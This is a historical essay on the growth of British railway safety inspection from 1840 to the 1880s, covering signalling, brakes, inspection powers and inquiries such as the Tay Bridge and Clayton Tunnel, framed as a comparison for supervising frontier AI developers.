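# Railway Safety Inspection in Britain and Its Lessons for Frontier AI

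## What made early railways dangerous, and who was responsible for safety?

Railway safety inspection in Britain began in 1840, when Parliament required railway companies to report accidents that injured people and allowed the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, to appoint engineers to examine new lines. These inspecting officers came from the army's Royal Engineers. From August 1840 they also investigated serious accidents and reported on the causes. *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015), published by today's regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, lists exploding engines, broken rails, poor brakes, missing signals and cows on the line among the inspectors' findings.

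This history now comes up in arguments about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools with little human direction. People compare the supervision of frontier developers with that of the early railways because private firms built both technologies quickly and in competition, while officials knew less about them than the firms' engineers did. In one version of the comparison, the state supervised railways heavily at first and relaxed once operators had earned its trust, and AI developers could follow the same path.

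Before drawing lessons from British railways, we need to know how far inspection made them safe, and whether supervision began heavy and eased as operators earned trust. The idea that supervision eased needs to be checked against the record, because the inspectors' powers grew for most of the nineteenth century.

### A main line around 1840

The London & Birmingham Railway opened in 1838 and ran for 112½ miles. It had a separate track for each direction, so away from stations and junctions, its signals were mainly needed to stop one train running into the back of another. The company posted sworn constables, known as policemen, along the line at intervals of one to three miles. Tring Local History Museum's *Notes and Extracts on the History of the London & Birmingham Railway* says they were equipped with flags for the day, a lamp with coloured lights for the night, and a sand glass to time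 the gap between trains.

Early railways kept trains apart by time-interval working, which required a set number of minutes to pass before the next train could follow. Railway policemen timed the interval with a sand glass. On a typical line, according to Rail Engineer's *Railway 200*, a history of signalling, the policeman kept the signal at danger for about five minutes after a train passed, then changed it to caution and, after a further wait, to clear.

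A man signalling trains on the London and Birmingham Railway had no way of asking the next man down the line whether the previous train had arrived. William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone had demonstrated their electric telegraph on the railway in 1837, between Euston and Camden, but the directors would extend it to Birmingham only if the neighbouring Grand Junction company continued it to Liverpool, and the Grand Junction refused. According to Tring Local History Museum, when a train was badly overdue, the company sent a spare engine or a man on a horse to look for it. Timetables were little help because towns kept different times. Warburton, in *The Railway Inspectorate* (2017), notes that Captain Melhuish, on his first inspection in 1840, found clocks in different towns 10 to 15 minutes apart, which is more than the interval between trains, and suggested that every railway keep London time.

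A driver who saw danger ahead could not stop quickly. Only the tender (the vehicle behind the engine that carried its coke and water) and a few of the carriages or wagons had brakes, and several men, each in his own part of the train, wound them on by hand. In his 1841 manual, *Practical Rules for the Management of a Locomotive Engine*, the engineer Charles Hutton Gregory told drivers to shut off steam between a quarter and half a mile before a station, and sooner in wet or frosty weather, when the brakes gripped less well.

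According to the Board of Trade's report of February 1842, excerpted in The Peel Web's *Railway accidents*, trains or engines ran into others travelling ahead of them on the same line 17 times between August 1840 and April 1841, and five times in the next nine months. The Board's officers credited much of the drop to precautions they had recommended, such as fixed signals at stations and better tail lamps, though railways kept using the time interval.

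### Why five minutes was not enough

Two trains running five minutes apart at 40 miles an hour have 3⅓ miles between them. If the first breaks down out of sight of the last policeman it passed, he knows only when it went by. Once his sandglass has run for five minutes, he lets the second train through at caution. A longer interval would not prevent this danger, because after ten minutes he would show clear and the second train would come on at full speed.

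If the second driver gets no further warning and does not slow down, his train reaches the first one five minutes after the breakdown. He does not know about the breakdown, so he has only the distance he can see in which to stop. In the Board of Trade's *Accidents Appertaining to the Management*, a set of inquiry reports from 1856, Captain Henry Tyler described a collision near Bangor in north Wales where curves hid the train ahead until it was about 300 yards away. At 40 miles an hour, a train covers that distance in 15 seconds.

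How much room did the driver need? The best measurements come from trials near Newark in 1875, which the American railway regulator Charles Francis Adams described four years later in *The Battle of the Brakes*, on the Catskill Archive. A train with hand brakes only, running at an average of 47 miles an hour, took 1,120 yards to stop. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so from 40 miles an hour the figure is

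1,120 × (40 ÷ 47)² ≈ 810 yards.

A driver who saw the obstruction at 300 yards, and whose brakes all went on at once, would still hit it at nearly 32 miles an hour. This is a rough guide, because trains in 1840 were lighter than those at Newark, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact number. Another passage on the Catskill Archive gives a stopping distance of half a mile or more from 45 miles an hour, which would still mean about 700 yards from 40. The driver might see far enough ahead to stop on straight track in clear daylight, but not on a curve, at night or in fog.

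The companies tried to protect a stopped train by sending a man back along the line with a red flag or lamp. Gregory wanted him about three-quarters of a mile behind the train. The London & North Western, which absorbed the London & Birmingham in 1846, set a minimum of 600 yards for a failed engine in its 1847 rules. A man walking at four miles an hour takes just over five minutes to cover 600 yards, and by then the second train would have arrived, so he had to start at once and run. At Rhyl in August 1856, an eighteen-year-old brakesman was greasing axle boxes when he saw an express coming, having thought the station signals would protect his goods train. He had gone back 10 or 12 yards when the express hit the train.

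A time interval between trains could fail even if neither train stopped, because a fast train could catch a slow one. At Bangor, as Tyler explained to the Board of Trade, a goods train had left Conway at 20 miles an hour with 14¼ miles to go, and the mail train had followed 17 minutes later at 40. The goods train was then 5⅔ miles ahead, so the mail, gaining at 20 miles an hour, would catch it after another 17 minutes, or 11⅓ miles, well short of Bangor. They collided a little further on than that, and an assistant brakesman died. The regulations required a gap of only five minutes, which would have let the mail catch the goods train in 3⅓ miles.

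### Block, lock and brake

Tyler, an inspecting officer from 1853 and later the chief inspector, repeatedly urged the companies to make ten improvements. The Friends of the National Railway Museum's *The redoubtable Captain Tyler* lists them, and they range from staff training to the fastening of tyres on wheels. Three became the inspectors' main demands, and Parliament made them compulsory on passenger railways in 1889.

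The block system replaces the interval of time, which Tyler called "illusory" in his list, with an interval of space. The company divides the line into sections and puts a signalman with a telegraph instrument at each end. Before letting a train into a section, the first signalman asks the second whether the previous train has left it. He keeps his signal at danger until the second confirms that it has and accepts the new train, however long that takes. In the example above, the second driver would have waited at the entrance to the section instead of approaching the stopped train.

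Companies disliked the delay caused by the block system, which allowed only one train into a section of track at a time. A railway writer quoted by Tring Local History Museum remembered critics joking that the word "block" described what the system would do to the traffic. The Great Western had tried a simple form of the system by telegraph in 1839. The London & North Western installed instruments between London and Rugby in 1855, with a signalman about every two miles. But it treated the message that a train was in the section only as a caution and let two, three or even four trains in at once, and collisions continued.

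Interlocking prevents a different mistake, in which a signalman sets the points at a junction for one route but clears the signals for a conflicting one. Points are the movable rails that send a train from one track to another. Ten levers with two positions each can be set in 1,024 ways. *Principles of Interlocking* says that most of the ways to work unconnected levers were useless and many were dangerous. Interlocking connects the levers with sliding metal bars. The lever for a signal will not move until the levers for the points are in the right position, and the points cannot move while the signal is clear. A confused or tired signalman can still delay a train, but he cannot clear signals for two routes that cross.

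The third remedy was the continuous automatic brake. "Continuous" means that every vehicle has a brake and the driver can apply them all at once. After the Newark trials, in which eight designs competed over some seventy runs, the Royal Commission on railway accidents concluded that a train at 50 miles an hour on level track should be able to stop within 275 yards. By the same rule of squares, a train at 40 miles an hour should stop within 176 yards. At that speed, the driver who sees a stopped train 300 yards ahead now stops with more than 120 yards to spare, where with hand brakes he would have hit it at 32 miles an hour.

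An automatic brake applies itself if the train divides or the system fails. In August 1858 a coupling broke on an excursion train near Round Oak, in the West Midlands. Seventeen carriages and a brake van rolled back downhill into the second part of the excursion, which was following, and 14 people died. An automatic brake would have gripped the wheels as soon as the coupling broke. Adams also thought that a brake that works ninety-nine times in a hundred but does not apply itself on failure was certain to end in disaster, because crews come to rely on it.

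All three devices left some dangers in place. For instance, none could make a driver obey a signal. In November 1840, the driver of the second engine on a goods train kept steam on near Harrow despite a warning, and ran into an engine standing on the line.

### Who answered for safety

Railway companies were responsible for safety on their own lines. Each company needed an Act of Parliament to build its line, and the Act normally fixed its maximum charges, but as The Peel Web points out, there was almost no general law on how to run a railway. Directors and managers chose the signals and brakes, wrote the rules and decided how many men to employ. The Board of Trade's inspecting officers could examine a new line before it opened, under powers that Parliament extended in stages up to 1871. Once trains were running, the officers could only make recommendations, which the company was free to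 reject.

When somebody died, a coroner (the local official who investigates violent or unexplained deaths) held a public inquest. The blame tended to fall on the man nearest to the accident. After the Harrow collision, it fell mainly on the driver of the second engine, who had died in the crash. Evidence at the same inquest showed that the driver of the first engine could not read or write his name, and that many other drivers could not either. The company was responsible for whom it hired and how it gave them their instructions.

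The inspectors spread the blame more widely. They investigated 71 accidents in 1856, and the Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways* sorts these by cause. Negligence by junior staff contributed to 27 of them but was the only cause of six. Circumstances that nobody could have guarded against contributed to seven. The other causes were things a company controlled, such as missing or inadequate signals (15 accidents) and too little brake power (seven). The report concluded that a very large majority of the collisions would not have happened if drivers had been able to stop within three or four hundred yards.

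Train accidents also accounted for only part of the toll. The companies reported 281 people killed on the railways that year, including 142 railway workers, 67 trespassers and 27 passengers. Only eight of the passengers died from causes beyond their own control. In its early returns, the Board of Trade had not asked companies to report staff accidents that posed no danger to the public.

Parliament could have changed this division of duties. In May 1851, according to Hansard, Sir George Clerk blamed a run of fatal accidents on the short intervals between trains and asked whether the authorities had the power to act, or would seek it. Five years later, the five-minute rule was still in force on the line through Rhyl. The stationmaster there asked his superintendent in writing on 1 June 1856 for a signal further out, to protect goods trains while they shunted. He still didn't have it on 2 August,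 when an express ran into a goods train and injured two passengers. Tyler told the Board of Trade that the request was sensible and that he hoped the company would now grant it.

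## Were the early railways heavily supervised?

In the 1850s, the British state supervised railways closely before they opened but only loosely afterwards. A company had to satisfy a government engineer before it could carry passengers on a new line, and he could delay the opening for months. Once trains were running, he could do little more than advise.

### The Acts of 1840 and 1842

Under the UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1840*, a company had to give the Board of Trade a month's notice before opening a line, or pay £20 for every day it ran without notice. If the Board asked, the company also had to report its traffic, its charges and every accident that injured someone. The Board could send an inspector to any railway to examine the stations, works, engines and carriages at any reasonable time, and anyone who obstructed him risked a £10 fine. But the inspector had no power to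 act on what he found. Even if he told the Board that a new line was dangerous, the company could still open it when the month was up.

The Board could also strike down a company's byelaws, but only those that applied to people other than the company's own staff, such as passengers. The power therefore gave it little control over how the company ran its railway.

Parliament tried to keep the inspectors independent by barring anyone who had been a railway director or held a paid office in a railway company within the previous year. It put no limit on inspectors leaving to work for railway companies. According to steamindex's *Inspecting Officers (Railways)*, a collection of short biographies, companies repeatedly asked Captain Joshua Coddington, an inspector from 1844 to 1847, to manage their lines. He eventually left to run the Caledonian Railway, which guaranteed him the post for ten years.

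The UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1842* gave the inspectors' opinions some force. If an officer reported in writing that opening a line would endanger the public, the Board could order the company to postpone the opening for up to a month. It could renew the order each time an officer reinspected the line and found it still unsafe. An order bound the company only if the company received a copy of the officer's report.

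The power covered only passenger lines, and Parliament dropped the 1840 requirement to give notice of goods-only lines. An inspector could object only to "incompleteness" of the works or track, or to insufficient provision for working the line. The Act did not mention bad design, so it was unclear whether he could object to a finished bridge that he distrusted.

A company that opened in defiance of an order had to pay £20 a day. How much that hurt depended on the size of the railway. Captain Douglas Galton was the secretary of the Board's railway department, and Galton's *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade* for 1858 gives average receipts and working costs. A 12-mile line in Ireland with average receipts of £1,041 a mile and costs at 40 per cent of receipts would have cleared

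12 × £1,041 × 0.6 ÷ 365 ≈ £20 a day.

The fine would have wiped out its profit. For a main line as long as the London & Birmingham, the same calculation using the English averages gives about £450 a day, so a £20 fine would have been a minor expense.

The 1842 Act also gave the Board a few powers over lines already open. Companies had 48 hours to report any accident that seriously injured a member of the public. The Board could decide whether the gates at a level crossing should normally close off the road or the railway, and it could restrict traffic from private sidings that joined a passenger line. If two companies shared a station or junction and could not agree how to work it safely, the Board could settle the matter, but only if one of them asked.

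### The Railway Board and the Commissioners

In the 1840s the government twice set up a separate body for railways. The first was the Railway Board of 1844, under Lord Dalhousie, then vice-president of the Board of Trade. Companies were sending Parliament a great many bills for new lines, many of which would compete for the same traffic. Dalhousie's board compared the schemes in each district and advised MPs which to approve.

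Many MPs resented the Railway Board's advice on which lines to build. Hansard records that in April 1845 one MP said the bills before the House involved £100 million of property and 4,000 miles of railway, and asked whether its committees were to be "the mere puppets of the Board of Trade". An unfavourable report could drive down a company's share price but was not binding, so the Railway Board made enemies without settling the choice of lines. Sir Robert Peel's government left MPs free to overrule the Railway Board, and dissolved it in 1845.

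A year later Parliament transferred the Board of Trade's railway powers, and its inspectors, to independent Commissioners of Railways. Parris's *Government and the Railways in Nineteenth-Century Britain* dates the Commissioners to 1846–51. A bill to widen their powers failed in 1847, and then the number of new schemes fell sharply. Galton counted 270 railway Acts in 1846, authorising 4,538 miles of line. In 1850 there were 34, authorising eight miles. A separate commission was hard to justify for so little business, and in 1851 Parliament returned its duties to the Board of Trade.

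The two bodies ended because MPs did not want officials choosing the lines and the investment boom that had made the choice urgent was over, not because the railways had behaved well. Throughout this period, the inspectors kept the power to postpone a line's opening.

### The Requirements, and twelve miles to Ballynahinch

At first the inspectors had no written standard, and worked out what to ask for by studying what the companies were doing. According to Warburton, on 29 April 1858 the Board sent the companies its first list of what its officers would expect to see before a passenger line opened. The items on it became known as the Requirements. They were not law, and an inspecting officer could relax or change them at his discretion, but a company that ignored them risked having the line's opening postponed.

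The list grew with experience. The 1860 edition recommended grouping signal and point levers together and included the first elementary rules for interlocking. It also covered bridges for the first time, limiting the stress in wrought iron to five tons per square inch. The Board added a limit for steel in 1877.

In *Reports of Inspections of New Lines of Railway*, Tyler and his colleagues describe what happened in the summer of 1858 when the Belfast and County Down Railway wanted to open about 12 miles of single track from Comber to Ballynahinch. Captain Tyler made the first inspection in June. He found signals, fencing and crossing gates missing, rock too close to the sides of the carriages, and no buffer at the end of the line. The company's engineer had just admitted that the work was less advanced than he had thought, and the company withdrew its notice of opening.

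Lieutenant-Colonel William Yolland inspected the line again in mid-July. In one place the rails lay almost on the bare earth, with too little ballast, the stone bed that holds a track steady. Signalmen could not see some of the distant signals they worked. Yolland also wanted the company to hang these signals so that they would show danger if the wire broke. The Board ordered a month's delay. Captain George Ross returned on 10 August and found the track and fencing much better but the signals still unfinished. The Board ordered another month's delay.

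By then someone had also noticed that the company had confused two roads at Saintfield, building a bridge where it had permission for a level crossing and a crossing where it needed a bridge. The company had originally proposed eight crossings, but the Board's officer had objected to five and Parliament had allowed only the other three. The directors apologised and promised under seal to correct the mistake if Parliament would not legalise the crossing. On 8 September the Board let the line open, on condition that the company use only one engine at a time and start building the missing bridge at once. Its engineer expected the bridge to cost between £1,600 and £2,000.

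Delays like this were common, so passing an inspection was clearly more than a formality. Galton's report lists 39 lines, branches and additional tracks whose opening the Board postponed in 1858. He also picked out 29 of the year's openings as worth mentioning, and at least 18 of them are on that list, in whole or in part.

### What changed when the trains ran

On 4 January 1856 the engine of a goods train waiting in a siding on the London & North Western moved too far forward and stood partly on the main line, causing an accident. The Board of Trade knew this danger well, and its officers always required new railways to have either a dead-end track to catch a vehicle that moved too far or a locked block across the rails. They could not require this on lines that were already open, so the oldest and busiest routes could lack protection that a new country branch had to have.

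There were also very few inspectors. After the reorganisation of November 1846 there were two, for a network that had 3,142 miles of line by the end of the year, including Ireland, according to Galton's figures. The 1858 reports on Ballynahinch name three inspecting officers. By the end of that year the network had grown to 9,506 miles, so the average length of line per inspector had roughly doubled, from about 1,570 miles to about 3,170. The open lines had 3,275 stations and 109,329 staff.

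Three men could examine the 426 miles of line that opened in 1858, but it was hard work. Charles Hutchinson, an inspector from 1867 to 1895, made 6,500 inspections and held 1,100 accident inquiries, according to steamindex. That is more than four inspections a week for 28 years, with an inquiry about every nine days. Regular checks on the whole network would have needed a much larger department. One MP put the cost of the inspectors in 1880 at only about £7,000 a year.

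The shortage of inspectors reflected a decision about who should run the railways. In 1858 a Commons committee on accidents concluded that the companies should remain responsible for management and that the government should not, as a rule, interfere. Galton agreed, and printed a translation of the French regulations to show what the alternative involved. He thought the state could hardly interfere in some details of running a railway without taking charge of them all. He also thought the companies' true interests in safety were nearly the same as the public's, and hoped the companies would come to see this.

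The UK Parliament's *Regulation of Railways Act 1871* gave the inspectors more power but did not change this division. They could now summon a company's managers and staff, demand answers and require its books and papers. The Act also gave accident inquiries a firm legal basis and required the Board to publish the reports. Companies had to report any accident that killed or injured anyone, and any passenger train collision or derailment even if nobody was hurt.

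The Act also extended the opening procedure to new tracks, stations, junctions and level crossings on existing passenger lines. Inspectors were already checking some of these additions. In 1858 the Board had postponed the opening of second tracks in Ireland and additional tracks near London. After 1871, a company needed the inspector's approval for a junction it rebuilt on an old line, but not for one it left unchanged.

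But the section of the Act that let the Board appoint inspectors also barred them from exercising "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company". Until Parliament changed the law in 1889, an inspector could make a manager explain why a junction had no interlocking, and publish the answer, but he could not order the manager to install interlocking.

### Could an inspector judge a new design?

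Inspectors could check familiar things like fences and signals more easily than a new kind of bridge, but their first serious embarrassment involved ordinary construction. In June 1846 Major-General Charles Pasley, the inspector-general, approved the North British Railway's line from Edinburgh to Berwick, before its earthworks had been through an autumn. Heavy rain in September damaged its bridges and embankments and left 19 miles of track unusable. Pasley approved the temporary repairs by word of mouth, and some of those proved faulty too. A reorganisation that November abolished his post, and he left the inspectorate.

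He had also passed Robert Stephenson's new bridge over the River Dee at Chester. Stephenson, one of Britain's most respected engineers, had used long cast-iron girders with wrought-iron bars fixed along them, which he expected to share the load. Cast iron is strong when squeezed but brittle when stretched, and the lower edge of a loaded girder stretches. On 24 May 1847 a girder broke under a passenger train, and five people died. Workmen had added weight to the bridge that day by spreading stone over its timber deck to protect it from sparks.

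Captain Lintorn Simmons, who investigated for the Commissioners of Railways, ran an engine over the remaining girders and watched them bend several inches. He concluded that the wrought-iron bars added little or no strength. Engineers had built shorter bridges on the same principle, so an inspector checking this one against current practice might well have passed it. A Royal Commission then spent two years studying iron in railway bridges. In 1849 it advised against laws on their form and proportions, because engineers needed freedom to develop a subject that was still new. By Warburton's account, the Board did not rule out cast iron in bridges until 1881, and it still allowed the metal in arched ribs, where the load squeezes it.

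Simmons was more cautious than Pasley. In 1849 he declined to approve John Fowler's Torksey Viaduct over the Trent. The viaduct used tubular girders, which were hollow beams of riveted wrought-iron plate. The design was novel, and Simmons was not satisfied that it was safe. Members of the Institution of Civil Engineers discussed the case and protested that a government officer was holding up a bridge that had passed every practical test. The railway's supporters threatened to seek a parliamentary inquiry. In the spring of 1850 the inspectors reconsidered and approved the bridge unchanged, and it carried trains until 1959.

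So within three years the inspectors had approved a novel bridge that fell and refused one that stood. The two cases do not prove that they were poor judges, since Stephenson had made the same mistake at Chester, and Simmons's caution after that collapse is easy to understand. But critics kept questioning their competence. In 1857 an MP repeated the question of why the government thought army engineers were the best people to inspect railways at home when it had turned to civilian contractors to build its supply railway in the Crimean War.

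### The Tay Bridge

The Tay Bridge crossed the estuary at Dundee and was about two miles long. The engineer Thomas Bouch had planned to use brick piers, but after trouble with the foundations he used lighter iron columns for part of it, braced with diagonal ties. Hutchinson inspected the bridge early in 1878, running heavy engines across to see how much it bent, and recommended a speed limit of 25 miles an hour. He also wrote that he would like to observe "the effects of a high wind" while a train was crossing (quoted on steamindex).

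He did not delay the opening for one. Hansard dates his report to 5 March 1878 and the collapse to 28 December 1879, when the highest part of the bridge fell in a gale with a train on it, killing everyone on board. Passenger trains had been using the bridge for almost nineteen months, since 1 June 1878. Warburton mistakenly gives six months.

The Board of Trade appointed a court under the 1871 Act: Yolland, by then the chief inspecting officer; the civil engineer William Barlow; and Henry Rothery, who normally investigated shipwrecks. They agreed that the main cause was the diagonal bracing and its fastenings, which were too weak to resist a strong wind from the side, although the columns could carry the weight of the bridge and its trains. In tests, the lugs that joined the ties to the columns could bear no more than a third of the load their size suggested. *Court of Inquiry Findings* explains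 that Rothery wrote a separate, much longer report because he wanted to assign blame and his colleagues did not.

Rothery blamed Bouch above all, for a bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained". Bouch had told the court that he had made no special allowance for wind. Rothery also criticised the foundry for its castings and the North British Railway for letting trains exceed Hutchinson's recommended speed limit, which was only advisory. He reached no verdict on Hutchinson himself, but wrote that nobody could be excused in future for ignoring wind pressure on a structure like this.

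### Who should answer for a new design?

The Board of Trade defended Hutchinson in July 1880 by defining his job narrowly. It said an inspecting officer checks a design against the precautions "which practice and experience have proved to be necessary". If he made himself responsible for every new design, or imposed rules that the profession did not accept, the Board said, he would be taking over the civil engineer's responsibility, which Parliament had not asked him to do. After Torksey, the Board had reason to be wary of disputing engineering questions with engineers.

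Joseph Chamberlain, who became President of the Board of Trade in 1880, thought wider powers would do harm. In a passage that Warburton quotes, he argued that requiring a department to correct and guarantee designs would hold back engineers' enterprise and replace their real responsibility with "the unreal and delusive responsibility of a public office". An engineer whose bridge falls may lose his career. If an official has approved his drawings, he can point to the approval, and he may check his own work less carefully because someone else is checking it. The official has reason to be too cautious, since he takes the blame for a collapse but gets little credit for a bold bridge that stands. Chamberlain applied the same reasoning to bridges already in use, telling the Commons in 1882, according to Hansard, that regular inspections would need "an army of officials" and would increase the danger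 by making the companies feel less responsible.

The argument depends on engineers taking more care when they alone are responsible. Bouch was responsible for every part of his design, but he made no special allowance for the wind. An engineer who fears blame may be less likely to cut corners, but he can still underestimate a danger that a second person might catch by asking questions.

The doctrine also left responsibility less clear than Chamberlain wanted. The Board did not vouch for the design of the Tay Bridge, but it allowed passengers to cross, and people could reasonably take that as an official opinion that the bridge was safe. Sir Alexander Gordon told the Commons in July 1880 that the inspectors existed to guarantee the safety of railways and bridges before they opened, and that the Board was as much on trial as the company. He wanted the committee considering a new Tay Bridge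 to see Hutchinson's report. According to Hansard, Chamberlain replied that the committee was there to settle engineering and commercial questions, not to judge the Board's officers, and Gordon withdrew the proposal.

The question came up again within months, after floating ice damaged the railway bridge over the Solway. Hansard records that in February 1881 an MP asked whether the inspector who had passed the bridge had considered the pressure of ice. Checking a design against past practice helps least with dangers like these, because if engineers have no accepted rule about wind or ice, the inspector has nothing to compare the design with.

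Hutchinson had thought of the wind, and without redesigning the bridge he could have asked Bouch what wind pressure he had allowed for and seen the calculation before recommending that the bridge open. The 1842 Act gave Hutchinson no clear power to insist, since the bridge was finished, but Bouch's answer would have revealed the problem. Bouch would have kept control of the design but had to defend it to someone else. Chamberlain's objection to officials guaranteeing designs is much weaker against this kind of questioning.

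The Board supervised bridges somewhat more closely after the Tay Bridge disaster. In 1881, a committee it had appointed recommended that railway bridges in exposed places should withstand a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot, which gave inspectors a rule to apply. The Board also sent lawyers and witnesses to the parliamentary committee on the new Tay Bridge, as Chamberlain confirmed in Hansard in 1882. Hutchinson and Major Francis Marindin inspected the Forth Bridge every three months during its construction.

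Visits during construction could catch faults that a calculation would miss. On the Tay Bridge, poor castings and badly shaped bolt holes had weakened the columns before Hutchinson arrived, and trial runs with heavy engines in calm weather did not reveal these faults. But two inspectors who could regularly visit one great bridge could not do the same for every bridge in the country. According to Hansard, the President of the Board of Trade was still telling MPs in 1910 that inspecting officers tested bridges before passenger trains used them, and that the companies were responsible for maintaining them afterwards.

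## How did an accident inquiry produce a lesson?

An accident gave the inspectors their best chance to change how a company worked once its line was open. The first accident they investigated happened near Howden in Yorkshire on 7 August 1840, three days before the Act that created their job became law. A Hull and Selby Railway train was carrying both passengers and goods. The wagon just behind the tender held a cast-iron part for a weighing machine. The part weighed about two and a half tons and was about two and a half feet longer than the wagon. It fell onto the rails and derailed the carriages behind it. Three passengers died at once and two more later.

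The Board of Trade gave the inquiry to Lieutenant-Colonel Sir Frederic Smith, its first inspector-general. On 19 September, six weeks after the accident, The Spectator reported that he was still only about to visit the line. Smith questioned the driver, the guard and the men who had loaded the casting or seen it on the wagon. They said either that the casting had ropes round it or that they could not remember. A civil engineer who had shared a carriage with those killed thought it had none. Transport Policing History's *An Early Railway Accident and An Early Railway Policeman* (2026) follows one of Smith's witnesses, the railway constable Jonathan Dunn. At the inquest, Dunn told the coroner that he had seen no chain, only a half-inch rope that the metal had rubbed to pieces.

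Smith accepted that there had probably been ropes but concluded that the men at Selby had failed to secure the load. He recommended that wagons have a frame to hold large items in place, and that the goods foreman inspect each loaded wagon himself and confirm in writing that it was safe. The frame would hold a badly tied load, and the signature would show who had checked it.

### From the accident to the company's reply

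By the 1850s inquiries followed a routine. The company notified the Board of an accident, and the Board instructed an inspecting officer to investigate. He examined the site, questioned the staff and sent the Board a report on the causes, usually with recommendations. The Board then sent the company a copy to put before its directors.

The Board of Trade could order an inquiry within two days of an accident and have a report within two weeks. After an accident near Broughton, in north Wales, on 12 May 1856, it issued instructions on 14 May and had a report by 24 May. The pace was similar twenty years later. *BoT Report into Accident at Brierfield*, which the Lancashire & Yorkshire Railway Society put online in 2023, covers a collision on 30 October 1876. The Board ordered an inquiry on 1 November, and the inspector reported a week later. The Board could act even faster after a serious accident.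 In July 1876 its president, Sir Charles Adderley, told MPs that he had telegraphed Tyler to go to the scene of an accident near Bristol as soon as the news arrived. According to Hansard, the railway company had told Adderley only what was already in the newspapers.

Directors waited longer for the findings after some accidents than others. The Lancashire & Yorkshire had an accident on 4 March 1853, and the Board of Trade sent its directors the report 41 days later, on 14 April. After the Staplehurst accident of 9 June 1865, the South-Eastern's directors waited 13 days for Captain Rich's report.

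The Board of Trade's covering letters show how little it could do after an accident inquiry. When Yolland found the Ballynahinch line unfit to open in 1858, the Board sent the company his report and directed it to postpone the opening. A letter about an accident began in nearly the same words but included no order. A company could also propose its own remedy. In 1853 the Great Western sent the Board a plan for letting guards and drivers communicate on a moving train, and the Board asked an inspecting officer to examine the system once it had been running long enough to test.

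Until the 1871 Act, the inspectors also depended on the companies for evidence. In 1858 a Commons committee recommended giving the Board full powers to investigate accidents. According to Hansard, the government told MPs in February 1865 that these powers were unnecessary because inspectors already looked into every accident and the companies willingly gave them the information they wanted.

A recommendation had more force on a new line, because the inspectors could add it to the Requirements. A lesson from an accident on an existing line could then become a condition for opening a new one.

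### Clayton Tunnel

On Sunday 25 August 1861 a train ran into the back of another in Clayton Tunnel, five miles from Brighton on the line to London. The collision killed 23 people and injured 176, making it the worst accident on Britain's railways up to then. Tyler investigated, and Igniting the Flame of Unity's *1861 Clayton Tunnel* reproduces most of his report.

The London, Brighton & South Coast Railway used time-interval working between Brighton and the tunnel, with a minimum gap of five minutes. The tunnel was just over a mile and a quarter long, with a signalman at each end. Henry Killick, at the south end, telegraphed Brown, at the north end, when a train went in, and Brown telegraphed back when it came out. Killick also had a signal 300 yards before his hut. Each train was supposed to turn it to danger by pressing a treadle beside the rail, and Killick turned it back to clear when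 the tunnel was empty.

Three trains for London left Brighton within about seven minutes. The first passed Killick's signal, but the signal stayed at clear. He did not correct it in time, and the second train passed it before Brown had reported the first one out of the tunnel. Killick ran from his hut waving a red flag. The second train's driver saw the flag and stopped inside the tunnel, but Killick did not know this.

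Brown then reported that the first train was out, and Killick told him that the second had gone in. Soon afterwards Killick asked whether the train was out, meaning the second. Brown thought he meant the first and said yes. Meanwhile the driver of the second train had started backing towards the entrance. Killick waved the third train on with a white flag, which at that time meant the line was clear, and the train collided with the second about 200 yards inside the tunnel.

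Tyler had to work this out from witnesses who disagreed. The stationmaster at Brighton gave departure times with gaps of five and nine minutes, which would have satisfied the company's rule. Tyler compared these with the times noted by guards, drivers, signalmen and passengers, allowing for a clock in the station yard that ran two minutes ahead of the one on the platform. He concluded that the real gaps were about three and four minutes. A signalman just outside the station told him he no longer insisted on more than three minutes. The company's traffic manager had not known anyone was breaking the rule.

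Brown claimed that Killick had asked his question only after the collision, but Tyler did not believe him. A passenger on the second train had seen Killick waving the white flag, and a guard had seen the signal turn to danger as his train passed it. Killick was unlikely to have cleared the signal again without hearing from Brown that the tunnel was empty.

The broken rule mattered because the first train, travelling at 25 or 30 miles an hour, would have taken about three minutes at most to go through the tunnel. If the second train had been five minutes behind, Brown would have reported the first train out before the second arrived, and Killick would not have needed his red flag.

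Tyler still put the main blame on the company's system. It used one telegraph needle for both tracks, gave the signalmen no books for recording trains, and separated trains outside the tunnel by time instead of distance. He ranked Brown's and Killick's mistakes second, because the system had made them likely. He ranked the faulty signal and the driver's decision to back his train last, since neither would have caused a collision if Killick had kept the third train out.

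The single needle explains why Tyler thought a better system would have prevented the signalmen's mistake. Because trains might be in the tunnel on both tracks at once, the needle could not stay pointing at "blocked" for either track. It returned to the middle after each message, and the men had to remember what was in the tunnel. Tyler wanted one needle for each track. When Killick reported a train going in, Brown would pin the needle for that track at "line blocked", and it would stay there at both ends until Brown saw the train come out. A third needle would carry questions and other messages. Brown might still misunderstand a question, but the needle in front of him would show whether the track was still blocked.

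Tyler wanted the company to use the telegraph in this way from Brighton to Hassocks Gate, beyond the tunnel. He thought this would probably need only one station in between and no extra signalmen, because the two at the tunnel could move. He also criticised the signalmen's hours. The traffic manager expected them to work 18 hours on alternate Sundays, but they had agreed among themselves to work 24 so that each could have a full day off. Fatigue probably played little part in this accident, since both men had just come on duty.

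### Would better signalling make the men careless?

The company argued that better mechanical safeguards would defeat their own purpose by making the men less alert. SREmG's *Clayton Tunnel Accident*, an account on a website about southern England's railways, adds that the company pointed to the collision, which had begun when a mechanical safeguard failed.

Tyler shared part of this worry. He had never recommended self-acting signals like Killick's for general use, because a man who almost always sees a signal change by itself may not notice when it fails. But the telegraph system he proposed required a signalman to act for every train, and the signalman could see from the needle whether he had done so. A record book would also keep his attention on the job and let a manager find out that trains were leaving three minutes apart.

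Although the company was resisting the block system, it already used it on about 20 miles of line between London and Reigate, which it shared with the South-Eastern. On the 33 miles from there to Brighton, it used the system only in the tunnel. Hansard records that in June 1856 James MacGregor, who had long helped to manage the South-Eastern, told MPs that the South-Eastern had a rule applying the same principle at every station on its line.

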